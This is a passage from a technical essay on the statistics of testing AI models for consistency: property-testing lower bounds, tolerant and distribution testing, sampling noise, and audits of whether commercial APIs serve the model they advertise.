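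Current models break additivity. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, divided a stock's next-day return into four ranges and asked 15 models for the probability of all 14 combinations that were neither impossible nor certain. In one case, the probabilities for two neighbouring ranges were 40.00% and 38.33%, which sum to 78.33%, but the model gave 81.67% for the two together. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the smallest margin that makes the whole set coherent when each answer can change by up to that amount. This margin averaged about 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 for Mistral Small 3.2. It measures the size of the errors, whereas ε measures how many answers are affected.

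When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. To measure how consistent the answers are for users who ask the questions separately, an evaluator should therefore ask each one in a new session.

A bias shared by several probabilities can be easier to see when more of them are added together. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, on questions with three mutually exclusive labels. Jev gave each label 38% on average, when coherence requires an average of 33.3%, so the probabilities for the three labels added up to 114% on average. The probabilities for a label and its negation added up to about 105%.

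The law of total probability resembles linearity less closely. It averages an event's probability over several cases, such as whether a news source is careful or careless, weighting each case by its probability. A question may have many such breakdowns, each implying an answer, but the resemblance to linearity is only an analogy because the proofs above don't cover products of probabilities. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models on questions where they had to infer the cases from records. The models passed nearly all simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of the cases add up to 1. Yet their direct answers differed from the implied ones, by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and by much more for some other models.

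### Comparing paraphrases

Paraphrase invariance requires the same answer to every wording of a question, so the expander theorem applies directly, but whether a real paraphrasing method produces an expander is an empirical question. Suppose a model answers 40% to formal wordings and 30% to casual ones, with equal numbers of each. If only one paraphrase in a thousand changes the style, comparing a random wording with its paraphrase finds a violation about once in a thousand tries, even though the model's distance from invariance is 1/2.

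Some evidence suggests that machine paraphrases mix poorly. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models such as GPT-4o paraphrase their own output 15 times in a row. The texts soon began to alternate between two similar forms, and switching between prompts or models did not stop this. The researchers kept the most probable of ten candidates each time, which may have encouraged repetition.

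An evaluator can avoid long chains by generating many paraphrases of the original question and comparing the answer to each with the answer to the original. If 2% of the answers differ, changing those would make all the answers agree, so the distance is at most 2%. But this bound covers only the wordings the method generates, weighted by how often it generates them, and users may phrase the question in ways it never produces.

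## Rules that no small number of queries can test

Linearity takes few queries to test because a wrong answer breaks many checks. Many rules lack this advantage, and for some the number of queries needed grows almost as fast as the number of questions the model can answer. The rules below are hard to test even when every input counts equally, whereas conjunctions are hard to test when the input distribution is unknown.

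### Forecasts that contradict each other only in large groups

Suppose a forecasting model covers a million events, and we ask it "Will an odd number of these three events happen?" for ten million randomly chosen groups of three. The model assigns each question a probability of 0% or 100%. Its answers are coherent if some list of outcomes, one for each event, would make them all right.

Suppose the model picks every answer by tossing a coin. Under any given list of outcomes, about half the answers are right. Some lists do better by luck, but Hoeffding's inequality shows that almost certainly no list makes more than 70% of the answers right, so at least three million answers have to change.

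A set of these answers can contradict itself only if some of its questions together mention every event an even number of times. For example, the groups ABC, ADE, BDF and CEF mention each of six events twice. Whatever happens, an even number of these four questions must have the answer yes, so a model that answers 100% to exactly three of them contradicts itself. When the groups are chosen at random, a counting argument shows that the probability is over 99.9% that no set of 900 or fewer questions mentions every event an even number of times. In that case, any 900 of the model's answers are coherent.

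A second model tosses a coin once for each event to decide whether it will happen, then answers every question accordingly, so it is perfectly coherent. But on any 900 questions its answers also look like independent coin tosses, so no tester, even an adaptive one, can distinguish the two models with 900 queries. With a thousand times as many events and groups, the same argument rules out testers with 900,000 queries.

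*Lower Bounds on Query Complexity for Testing Bounded-Degree CSPs* (2010) proves similar results for testers that also have to discover the constraints by querying them. It constructs sets of constraints that are far from satisfiable, although every subset up to a fixed fraction of the whole is satisfiable. The number of queries needed depends heavily on how many events each constraint involves. According to *A One-Sided Sublinear-Query Tester for Bounded-Degree 2SAT* (2026), about √n queries are enough for n events if each constraint requires two events to turn out differently, whereas equations about three events require a number of queries proportional to n.

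### Contradictions that are visible in three answers but hard to find

A rule can be hard to test even when three answers are enough to prove a violation, as Ben-Sasson, Harsha and Raskhodnikova showed in *Some 3CNF Properties Are Hard to Test* (2005). Each of their rules is a fixed list of constraints, which the tester knows, and each constraint involves only three yes-or-no answers. For example, if question C asks whether exactly one of A and B will happen, the answers to A, B and C must include an even number of yeses. Any inconsistent model breaks at least one constraint, and the three answers in that constraint prove the inconsistency. For some of these rules, however, even an adaptive tester needs a number of queries proportional to the number of questions.

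The proof uses models that violate exactly one constraint, chosen at random. If there are a million constraints, checking one at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the violation. These models are still far from consistent. Changing an answer to repair the broken constraint breaks other constraints that contain the same answer, and repairing those breaks still more. Ben-Sasson and colleagues choose the constraints so that the repairs must continue until a fixed share of all the answers has changed.

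A tester can try to save queries by combining constraints. If A, B and C must include an even number of yeses, and so must C, D and E, then A, B, D and E must too, which the tester can check without asking C. But Ben-Sasson and colleagues prove that combining any sizeable share of the constraints leaves a constraint on a sizeable share of the questions. A tester with too few queries can therefore check only a few constraints, even by combining them, and it finds the broken one with probability at most about 1 in 2,450.

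Choosing queries based on earlier answers doesn't help either. For rules of this kind, Ben-Sasson and colleagues show how to turn any tester into a non-adaptive one that never rejects a consistent model, with the same number of queries and no increase in the sum of the two error probabilities. Intuitively, the answers to A and B don't help predict whether the answer to C will be right, so the tester learns nothing useful until it has read all three.

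These results show how the number of queries needed grows with the number of questions, but they are much less informative about any particular size. Ben-Sasson and colleagues did not try to optimise their constants, and their lower bound for n questions is less than n/10²⁶ queries, which is no restriction for a billion questions. The coin-tossing example gives a more useful number, but only for a rule whose violations involve hundreds of answers.

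Rules whose constraints each involve only two yes-or-no answers are easier to test, because about √n queries are always enough for n questions. The date rule is of this kind once we simplify its answers to yes or no. Rules with three-answer constraints are hard to test only because so many answers must be read. *Computational Complexity in Property Testing* (2025) uses the hard constraints to build a rule that takes at least about n/log n queries to test, although a computer that reads every answer can check it in about n log n steps. For probability judgements in general, checking consistency can be intractable even after every answer has been read.

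An evaluator can often recognise a rule of this kind by checking whether breaking one constraint means breaking others. In the hard rules, no constraint follows from the others, so a model can break one and satisfy the rest. In the linearity test, most equations follow from others, so a single failure implies many more. Ben-Sasson and colleagues credit Daniel Spielman with the earlier, informal suggestion that a rule of this type may need highly redundant constraints to be testable.

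Since an AI model answers any question, the evaluator may be able to add the missing redundancy. In the example with a million events, we could ask whether an odd number of events will happen in random groups of any size. Coherent answers form a linear function, which takes few queries to test. To check the answer about A, B and C, we then ask about a large random group, and ask again after removing whichever of A, B and C are in it and adding the others. The two answers imply an answer about A, B and C, which we compare with the one the model gave directly. A few hundred queries would expose the coin-tossing model. But this tests a stricter rule than the original one, because a typical random group contains half a million events, and a model that answers perfectly about groups of three could fail on groups that large.

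### Accepting models that are slightly inconsistent

An ordinary tester only has to accept models that obey the rule everywhere. A real forecasting model will almost certainly break the date rule somewhere, and an evaluator may want to accept it if at most 1% of its answers need changing and reject it if at least 5% do. This calls for a tolerant tester, which Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld introduced in 2006. For two distances ε₁ < ε₂, an (ε₁, ε₂)-tolerant tester must

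- accept f with probability at least 2/3 if dist(f, P) ≤ ε₁, and
- reject f with probability at least 2/3 if dist(f, P) ≥ ε₂,

where dist(f, P) is the distance from f to the nearest function that obeys the rule P. Setting ε₁ to zero gives an ordinary tester. Tolerant testing is essentially the same problem as estimating the distance, because an estimate with an error below (ε₂ − ε₁)/2 shows which verdict to give.

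Some ordinary testers are slightly tolerant, because a small number of random queries will probably miss very rare bad answers. For linearity, a tester can tolerate more errors by estimating the violation rate, which is between one and three times the model's distance from linearity. A model at distance 1% has a violation rate of at most 3%, and one at distance 4% has a rate of at least 4%, so a fixed number of checks can distinguish them.

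Monotonicity over n yes-or-no features is very different. Chen, De and colleagues (2023), in *Mildly Exponential Lower Bounds on Tolerant Testers for Monotonicity, Unateness, and Juntas*, proved that for every ε from 1/√n up to 1, there are distances ε₁ and ε₂, with both ε₁ and the gap between them proportional to ε, for which a non-adaptive tolerant tester needs at least

2^(c·n^(1/4)/√ε)

queries, where c is a positive constant. For k-juntas, which depend on at most k of their inputs, they proved that a non-adaptive (0.1, 0.2)-tolerant tester needs at least 2^(c√k). The table compares ordinary and tolerant testing for fixed distances, leaving out logarithmic factors and the constants in the exponents. All the figures are for non-adaptive testers.

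| Rule | Ordinary testing | Tolerant testing, lower bound | Tolerant testing, best known tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone in n features | √n | 2^(n^(1/4)) | 2^(√n) |
| k-junta | k^1.5 | 2^(√k) | 2^(√k) |

To see where the exponent for juntas comes from, suppose we want to know whether 100 features explain nearly all of a model's bail decisions. We group records that match on all 100 features. The best rule based on those features assigns each group its majority decision, so the model's distance from that rule is the average share of minority decisions. To estimate this share, we need several records from the same group, which can differ only in the other features.

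The tester doesn't know which features are relevant. In a typical hard case, about half of them are. Two families of models then look identical unless the tester compares records from the same group that differ in roughly √k features or more. If it changes √k random features, the probability that it avoids all the relevant ones is only about 2^(−√k), or 1 in 1,024 for k = 100. The number of queries therefore becomes enormous only when k is large. The same is true of monotonicity and the number of features n, since n^(1/4) is only 10 when n is 10,000.

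*Optimal Non-Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing via Local Estimators* (Nadimpalli and Patel, 2024) gives the matching tester for juntas in the table. Its number of queries also depends on the gap between the two distances, with √(k log(1/(ε₂ − ε₁))) in the exponent. Testing monotonicity takes fewer queries if the evaluator accepts a wide gap. Chen and colleagues cite a tester that distinguishes a distance of ε from one about √n times larger, up to logarithmic factors, using a number of queries polynomial in n and 1/ε.

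It is unclear how much adaptivity would help. The best adaptive tester for juntas, which *Efficient Non-Adaptive Quantum Algorithms for Tolerant Junta Testing* (2025) credits to Chen, Patel and Servedio, uses about 2^(k^(1/3)) queries. According to Tal and Yuan's *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing* (2026), nobody had proved as of June 2026 that an adaptive tester needs more than a polynomial number of queries to distinguish distances of 0.01 and 0.49. Tal and Yuan did prove a lower bound of k^(c·log k) queries, for some positive constant c, when ε₁ is 1/2 − 1/k and ε₂ is 1/2 − 1/(2k²). For k = 100, these distances are 0.49 and 0.49995, so the bound concerns models that k features predict barely better than a coin toss.

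Noise can also make a rule hard to test by corrupting the answers that made it easy. Fischer and Fortnow, in *Tolerant Versus Intolerant Testing for Boolean Properties*, give an example that we can describe as a seating plan. A model assigns 1,000 workers to 1,000 desks, and no two workers may share one. It lists the workers with their desks 999 times, then lists the desks with their workers once. An ordinary tester checks that the 999 copies agree, then looks up a random worker's desk and checks that the reverse list names the same worker. A tolerant tester has to accept a model whose reverse list is nonsense, because that list is only 0.1% of the answers. It therefore can't rely on the reverse list and must search the original list for two workers at the same desk.

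Fischer and Fortnow used a more elaborate version of this idea to construct a rule about yes-or-no answers that an ordinary tester can test with a constant number of queries, while a tolerant tester needs at least n^c queries for some constant c > 0. *Hard properties with (very) short PCPPs and their applications* (Ben-Eliezer, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) raised this lower bound almost to n. However, Fischer and Fortnow cite a proof that for rules about networks, where each query checks whether two points are linked, any rule that can be tested with a constant number of queries can also be tested tolerantly with a constant number.

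### Guarantees that depend on extremely rare events

Differential privacy is a guarantee for programs that give random answers about a database, such as a hospital service that adds noise to its statistics. Roughly, the answers must reveal almost nothing about any one patient. Under pure differential privacy, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one record and any set E of possible outputs,

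Pr[output for D is in E] ≤ r · Pr[output for D′ is in E],

where r is a number slightly above 1, typically about 1.1. Approximate differential privacy adds a small allowance δ to the right-hand side.

Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, asked how many queries an outsider needs to verify that a program is differentially private. In each query, the outsider submits a database and receives one random output. For pure privacy, no finite number of queries is enough if the outsider has no information about how the program works. Suppose a private program returns an error message with probability one in a billion for both D and D′. Another program returns it with probability one in a billion for D but one in a billion billion for D′, a billionfold difference that badly violates the guarantee. A tester that submits each database a million times will see no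 error message at least 99.8% of the time, whichever program it is testing. For any larger number of queries, the message could be rare enough to go unseen just as often.

The same problem affects any rule that a model with random answers must never do something, because no finite number of queries can distinguish a probability of zero from every positive probability.

Approximate privacy is testable because the allowance δ covers such rare outputs, but testing it can take a very large number of queries. Gilbert and McMillan prove that the number of queries for each database must grow at least in proportion to 1/α², where α is the smallest excess over δ that the tester must detect, and almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs. δ is typically about 10⁻⁸, and detecting an excess of similar size requires around 10¹⁶ queries.

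Rare inputs also make the guarantee hard to test, because it covers every pair of neighbouring databases. Without information about the program, efficient verification is possible only if the guarantee may also fail for a small share γ of pairs. The number of queries is then roughly proportional to 1/(γδ²), with another factor that depends on the number of possible outputs. The value of 1/(γδ²) is a million if γ and δ are both 1%, and 10²⁴ if both are 10⁻⁸.

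Gilbert and McMillan also show that verifying privacy is at least as hard as breaking it, so a guarantee that can be verified with few queries only excludes programs that can be attacked with few queries. Suppose r₀ queries per database are enough to verify a guarantee. If a program is far from meeting it, an attacker can use r₀ outputs to tell some pair of neighbouring databases apart. The attacker runs the verification procedure on these outputs and a fresh set from one of the two databases. The procedure should accept if both sets come from the same database and reject otherwise.

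The owner of the program can help by supplying a full description of it, even if the tester doesn't trust the description. For approximate privacy, the number of queries then grows only as the square root of the number of possible outputs. Pure privacy becomes testable if every output has probability at least β > 0, but the number of queries must still grow at least in proportion to 1/β. If the rarest output has probability one in a billion, the tester needs on the order of a billion queries or more.

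Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some departures from correct behaviour are impossible for any efficient black-box tester to find.

### Worst-case functions and trained models

The proofs of these lower bounds use functions that researchers designed to defeat testers. Some violate one randomly chosen constraint out of many independent ones, some hide the relevant features among irrelevant ones, and others make the revealing output too rare for the tester to detect. The proofs give no evidence that training produces functions like these.

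A trained model's errors may well have more structure. A model that handles "exactly one of A and B" incorrectly will probably do so for many pairs of events, and so break a large share of the constraints of that form rather than a single one. Checking random constraints would find the problem quickly, even though the rule is hard to test in general. Similarly, Gilbert and McMillan describe a 2018 method by Ding and colleagues that searches for violations of differential privacy. The method had no theoretical guarantee, but it gave promising experimental results on programs that violated differential privacy often and were not designed to hide the violations.

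Gilbert and McMillan consider the worst case because the owner of a program may be dishonest. Their bounds are therefore worth taking seriously when a developer could gain by hiding violations. For an ordinary model, the bounds may be far too pessimistic, but nobody knows by how much, because no test has found the violations that matter most. An evaluator who tests one of these hard rules with few queries and concludes that the model is close to consistent is making an assumption about where the remaining violations are. The violations already found are weak evidence for that assumption, since tests tend to find the most structured violations first.

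## Testing random answers and whole output distributions

The tests so far have mostly assumed that a model always gives the same answer to the same query. But most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each at random according to probabilities the model computes. Each query then returns one answer drawn from a probability distribution, and the evaluator is testing that distribution.

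Temperature controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens, and the evaluator can try to remove the randomness by setting it to zero. The model should then always pick the most probable token, but its answers can still vary because its calculations may depend slightly on which other requests the computer is handling. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. Special software made all 1,000 answers identical, but companies that host models don't guarantee identical answers. Setting the temperature to zero also changes what the test measures, since users normally receive random answers. In one true-or-false example that *GYROval* cites, lowering the temperature from one to zero changed the expected result from 2/3 to 3/4.

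### Telling inconsistency from noise

When a model's answers vary randomly, it may give 40% for a Mars landing by 2035 and 30% for one by 2040 purely by chance. If its answers for both dates have the same distribution around 35%, the later date gets the lower answer in nearly half of single comparisons, even though the average answers are consistent. The evaluator therefore has to repeat each question and compare the averages.

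Say the model answers only yes or no, with a probability p = 0.4 of yes for 2035 and q = 0.3 for 2040. The evaluator asks each question r times and compares the shares of yes answers. The difference between the shares has a standard error of √([p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/r). For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the reversal, the true gap must be about 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29 standard errors, so

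r = 3.29² · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/(p − q)² ≈ 490.

The comparison takes 980 queries, compared with two for a model with fixed answers. If the probabilities were 40% and 39%, each question would need about 52,000 repetitions. No method avoids this growth. Telling apart two nearly fair coins whose chances of heads differ by ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*).

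Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no makes reversals easier to detect. If the stated probabilities have a standard deviation of five percentage points, about six repetitions of each question are enough to detect a ten-point reversal.

The difference matters most when violations are rare. With fixed answers, finding a violation rate of one in a million took three million checks, or six million queries. With noisy yes-or-no answers and ten-point reversals, the same search takes about three billion queries. About 150,000 consistent pairs with equal probabilities could still look suspicious by chance, and the evaluator would have to retest them. With stated probabilities, the first round takes about 36 million queries.

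### Testing a distribution by counting collisions

Some rules concern the whole distribution of answers. Paraphrase invariance, for example, requires two wordings of a question to produce the same distribution, and two distributions can have the same average without being the same. The usual measure of the difference between distributions p and q over n outcomes is the total variation distance,

d(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

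which equals the largest gap between the probabilities that p and q give to any event. In distribution testing, ε refers to this distance.

The basic problem is uniformity testing, which asks whether all n outcomes are equally likely or the distribution is ε-far from uniform. Oded Goldreich and Dana Ron proposed a tester in 2000 that only counts collisions, which are pairs of draws with the same outcome. Two draws collide with probability

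Σ pᵢ² = 1/n + Σ (pᵢ − 1/n)².

The last sum is zero only for the uniform distribution. If p is ε-far from uniform, the differences |pᵢ − 1/n| add up to at least 2ε, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their squares add up to at least 4ε²/n. The collision probability is therefore at least (1 + 4ε²)/n. For instance, a distribution spread evenly over half the outcomes is at distance 1/2 from uniform and has twice the uniform distribution's collision probability.

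Drawing m samples gives about m²/2 pairs. Under the uniform distribution, about m²/(2n) of these pairs are collisions, with a standard deviation of about m/√(2n). A distribution that is ε-far from uniform produces at least 2ε²m²/n more collisions on average. For this excess to exceed the random variation, m has to be on the order of √n/ε².

Suppose n is 50,000, a typical number of tokens in a language model's vocabulary, and ε is 0.1. With 26,000 draws, the uniform distribution produces about 6,760 collisions, give or take 82, and a distribution at distance 0.1 produces at least 270 more. A threshold halfway between the two counts gives an error rate of about 5% in each direction. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) derives a formula for the best possible test when n is large, and the formula also gives 26,000 draws.

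This calculation doesn't account for the fact that, when p is far from uniform, a few frequent outcomes can make the number of collisions vary much more. Goldreich and Ron's analysis therefore only showed that √n/ε⁴ draws are enough. In *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness*, Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2016) bounded this variation more carefully and proved that the tester needs only on the order of √n/ε² draws, which matches a lower bound by Liam Paninski. In the vocabulary example, however, their proof guarantees success only from about 18 million draws, so it establishes how the required number of draws grows but is little help in estimating how many an evaluator needs.

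### Known, unknown and slightly different distributions

A language model's next-token distribution is never close to uniform, so an evaluator will more often want to compare it with a known distribution q. This is identity testing, and it takes only a constant factor more draws than uniformity testing. To see why, imagine 100,000 numbered tickets, of which a token with known probability 3% owns 3,000. Each time the model produces that token, we pick one of its tickets at random. If the model's distribution is q, every ticket is equally likely, and any difference from q makes the tickets non-uniform by the same distance. (A full proof also has to deal with probabilities that don't correspond to a whole number of tickets.)

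Closeness testing asks whether two unknown distributions are equal, such as the distributions of a model's answers to two wordings of a question. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013) showed in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* that this takes on the order of max(n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), √n/ε²) draws. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) describes the hard case, in which the two distributions agree on a few frequent outcomes but differ on many rare ones. Collisions among the frequent outcomes then obscure those among the rare ones. An identity tester can correct for this because it knows which outcomes are frequent.

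The number of draws needed is manageable when answers are short. If the model answers in whole percentages, there are 101 possible outcomes, and comparing two wordings at ε = 0.1 takes on the order of 1,000 draws per wording.

Tolerance costs much more. As with functions, a tolerant tester must accept small differences, and for uniformity and identity this raises the number of draws to the order of n/(ε² log n), if the gap between the acceptable and unacceptable distances is about ε. That is hardly fewer than it takes to estimate the probability of every outcome. The increase is gradual, however. According to the lower bound in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021), a tester that must accept distance ε₁ and reject distance ε₂ needs on the order of

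√n/ε₂² + (n/log n) · [ε₁/ε₂² + (ε₁/ε₂²)²]

draws, so a very small ε₁ adds little. The table leaves out constants and uses ε = 0.1.

| Question | Draws needed | One token (n = 50,000) | Ten tokens (n ≈ 10⁴⁷) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, or equal to a known distribution? | √n/ε² | 22,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Are two unknown distributions equal? | larger of n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √n/ε² | 29,000 | 5 × 10³² |
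| Close to a known distribution, or far from it? | n/(ε² log n) | 460,000 | 9 × 10⁴⁶ |

The last column shows why these tests do not work on whole texts. There are 50,000¹⁰ strings of ten tokens, and even the square root of that number is about 3 × 10²³. A service that wrote a billion such strings a second would need ten million years to produce that many.

Real text is less varied than this. If only 20 tokens are plausible at each position, there are about 10¹³ strings, and identity testing takes on the order of 300 million draws. But every ten extra tokens multiply the number of draws by about three million. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) uses a different kind of structure, comparing a language model with a known distribution from a weighted automaton, a system that moves between a limited number of states and emits symbols with fixed probabilities. The tester shortens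 the infinite list of possible strings to a finite one, then runs an ordinary identity test. This works only if the evaluator has an automaton that describes what the model should do.

### Conditional samples and next-token probabilities

An evaluator can need far fewer samples if it can restrict which outcomes are drawn. In conditional sampling, the tester names a set of outcomes and receives a random draw from that set, with the relative probabilities unchanged. If a distribution is spread evenly over a hidden half of the outcomes, an ordinary tester has to wait for collisions. With conditional sampling, the tester can pick two outcomes at random and ask for several draws from just those two. About half the time, exactly one of the two belongs to the hidden half, and every draw returns it.

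*On the Power of Conditional Samples in Distribution Testing* (2012) proves that, with conditional samples, the number of queries needed to test uniformity doesn't depend on the domain size n. In *Faster Algorithms for Testing under Conditional Sampling* (2015), Falahatgar, Jafarpour and colleagues reduced the number of queries to about 1/ε² for identity testing and about (log log n)/ε⁵ for closeness testing. Even tolerant uniformity testing takes only about 1/ε² queries, according to *On Distribution Testing in the Conditional Sampling Model* (2020).

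Nobody can make a language model draw from an arbitrary set of texts in this way. Asking it to choose between two essays changes the prompt, which may change the essays' relative probabilities. But many models let the evaluator supply the first few tokens of an answer and receive the next one. For strings of L bits, *Improved Bounds for High-Dimensional Equivalence and Product Testing using Subcube Queries* (2024) shows that about L/ε² queries of this kind are enough to distinguish equal distributions from ε-far ones. Other kinds of conditioning also avoid the exponential growth. If the tester can fix any of the bits, about √L/ε² queries are enough to test uniformity (*Random Restrictions of High-Dimensional Distributions and Uniformity Testing with Subcube Conditioning*, 2019). If it can only redraw one position while all the others stay fixed, identity testing takes about L/ε queries for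 known distributions whose positions don't depend on each other too strongly (Blanca, Chen and colleagues, *Complexity of High-Dimensional Identity Testing with Coordinate Conditional Sampling*, 2022).

Price and colleagues studied the harder task of estimating the distance between two language models, which also provides a tolerant test. Some services return the probabilities of possible next tokens as well as the token itself. With these, the estimate is simple:

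1. Draw a string x from the first model.
2. Multiply its next-token probabilities to get the probability of the whole string, π(x) under the first model and μ(x) under the second.
3. Record 1 − μ(x)/π(x), or zero if this is negative.
4. Average the results over many strings.

A string with probability 2% under the first model and 1.5% under the second contributes 0.25. The expected contribution is the total variation distance. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 strings are enough to estimate it within 0.1 with 95% confidence, however long the strings are. The number of queries grows with string length only because each token needs its own query.

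The table shows the best known bounds, omitting constants and some logarithmic factors. K is the largest number of tokens that can come next, and ε is again 0.1.

| What the evaluator sees | Queries to estimate the distance | L = 10, K = 20 | L = 500, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole strings | n/(ε² log n), with n = K^L | 3 × 10¹³ | 10⁶⁴⁹ |
| A random next token after any beginning | L²K/ε² | 200,000 | 500 million |
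| All next-token probabilities | L/ε² | 1,000 | 50,000 |

The bound in the last row is tight. For the middle row, Price and colleagues proved only that about LK/ε² queries are necessary, so some tester may need fewer queries by a factor of L.

The probabilities that a service returns are slightly noisy. If their relative error is σ, the bound becomes (L + L²σ²)/ε². In one of the noisier settings that Price and colleagues measured, σ was 0.019, so noise would start to dominate only for strings longer than about 2,800 tokens. They also show that repeating the queries can distinguish noise from a real difference. As they repeated the queries, the estimated distance between two settings that ran the same code kept shrinking to the level they got from comparing a model with itself, but it levelled off at a higher value when the settings really differed.

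They then compared two programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, using the same small Qwen model in both. For 500-token answers to one prompt, the distance between the two output distributions was 0.586. Someone who knew both distributions could guess which program wrote a single answer with 79% accuracy. About half of this distance came from answers containing a token that one program had excluded from its 20 candidates. Recalculating the probabilities in batches of a different size changed the estimate to 0.363 or 0.423. With enough data, a test for exact equality would reject two unmodified copies of the same model, even though these results don't show that either program gives worse answers.

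### Checking which model an API serves

Many people use language models through an API, which connects them to a model running on another company's computers. The company could save money by serving a cheaper model than the one it advertises, such as a quantized version, whose weights are rounded to fewer bits. The customer usually sees only the text that the model produces.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as closeness testing. They collect answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model. Counting identical answers would be useless, because long answers almost never repeat. Instead, they count the positions at which two answers to a prompt have the same token. If A(P, Q) is the average count for one answer from P and one from Q, the test estimates

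A(P, P) + A(Q, Q) − 2A(P, Q),

which is zero if the distributions are equal and large if answers resemble others from the same source more than those from the other source.

In simulations with 25 prompts, ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. It achieves this by ignoring how tokens at different positions depend on each other. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another answers "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. The word at each position is "yes" half the time in both models, so the test can never tell them apart.

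Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one company's version of one model) that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. A flag shows that the answers differ, but the cause could be quantization, a different setting or a bug.

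The test by Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, needs only one API answer per prompt. It makes use of the fact that the evaluator can run the trusted copy as often as necessary:

1. Send 100 ordinary user prompts to the API, once each, and generate 100 answers to each prompt with the trusted copy.
2. Score every answer by how far down the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens its tokens tend to be (the average logarithm of their ranks).
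3. For each prompt, find the position of the API's score among the 100 trusted scores.
4. Reject the API if these positions are not spread evenly, according to a standard statistical test at the 5% level.

If the models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to fall at any position among the trusted answers, so this method also turns identity testing into uniformity testing. It makes cheating harder too, because a company cannot easily recognise ordinary prompts as an audit and send them to the real model.

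Zhu and colleagues measured the probability of detection as the share of substituted answers rose from zero to 100%, and averaged it over all shares. For 4-bit versions of three models, the average was 0.39 to 0.64, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for Gao and colleagues' test. Hidden instructions that made a model ignore its safety training gave averages of 0.86 to 0.90. But for 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, the average was 0.049. A test that ignored the answers and rejected 5% of the time would score 0.05, so the test had no power in these cases.

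Both tests also raised false alarms somewhat too often. They should have rejected an unchanged model 5% of the time, but when Zhu and colleagues ran the same model on a different type of chip, their test rejected it 6–9% of the time and the earlier test 8–14%. The earlier test also rejected one company's Mistral model every time, mainly because the API left out a space at the start of each answer.

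Choosing the prompts carefully can make a test much cheaper. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts where two candidates for the first output token are almost equally likely. At temperature zero, even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so one of the two answers disappears. They find these prompts by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial models they tried. Their method costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable black-box tests and needs no trusted copy of the model. But it detects only that something has changed since the first measurement, and the change could be harmless.

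### Honest variation and rare substitutions

Honest companies run the same model with different temperatures, hidden instructions and repetition penalties, so an auditor has to accept a range of output distributions. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) adjusted both earlier tests to accept 16 or more legitimate settings. With 200 requests and short answers, neither test ever detected a provider that replaced 10% of its answers.

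When only a share ρ of the answers comes from a substitute model, the distance between the advertised and actual output distributions is ρ times what it would be if all of them did. A test for a shift in the whole distribution then needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ρ², so detecting a 10% substitution takes about 100 times as many queries as detecting a complete one. *API-TAIL* instead looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. It first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, which accounts for most of the variation expected from an honest provider, then counts the answers that are still very unlikely.

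This test raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 apparently honest endpoints. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test conditions. In one of the other three, the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, and the test never detected it, even with 400 requests. These figures come from a company that compared its own method with alternatives it had adapted itself.

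The same distinction determines whether a test can find very rare misbehaviour. Suppose one answer in a million comes from a faulty version of the model. If those answers look ordinary individually and only their frequencies differ from the correct model's, detecting them can take on the order of 10¹² queries. If the evaluator can recognise each one as something the correct model would never write, three million queries are enough for a 95% chance of seeing one.

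## Searching for violations as models become more consistent

The number of random checks an evaluator needs for a 95% chance of finding a violation is about three divided by the violation rate. Violations therefore become harder to find as a model becomes more consistent. Evaluators can measure this effect directly in chess engines, because they can make an engine stronger by letting it search longer.

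### Four consistency rules for a chess engine

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays better than any human. Leela scores each position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win). It calculates the score by searching possible continuations, and the user sets how many positions, or nodes, it examines. The main tests used 400 nodes and settings that removed almost all randomness.

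Nobody knows the correct score for most positions, but the rules of chess imply relations between scores:

- Forced moves: if a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the expected result.
- Recommended moves: the expected result should also stay nearly the same after the move that Leela considers best.
- Position mirroring: giving White's set-up to Black and Black's to White produces an equivalent position.
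- Board transformations: if there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference.

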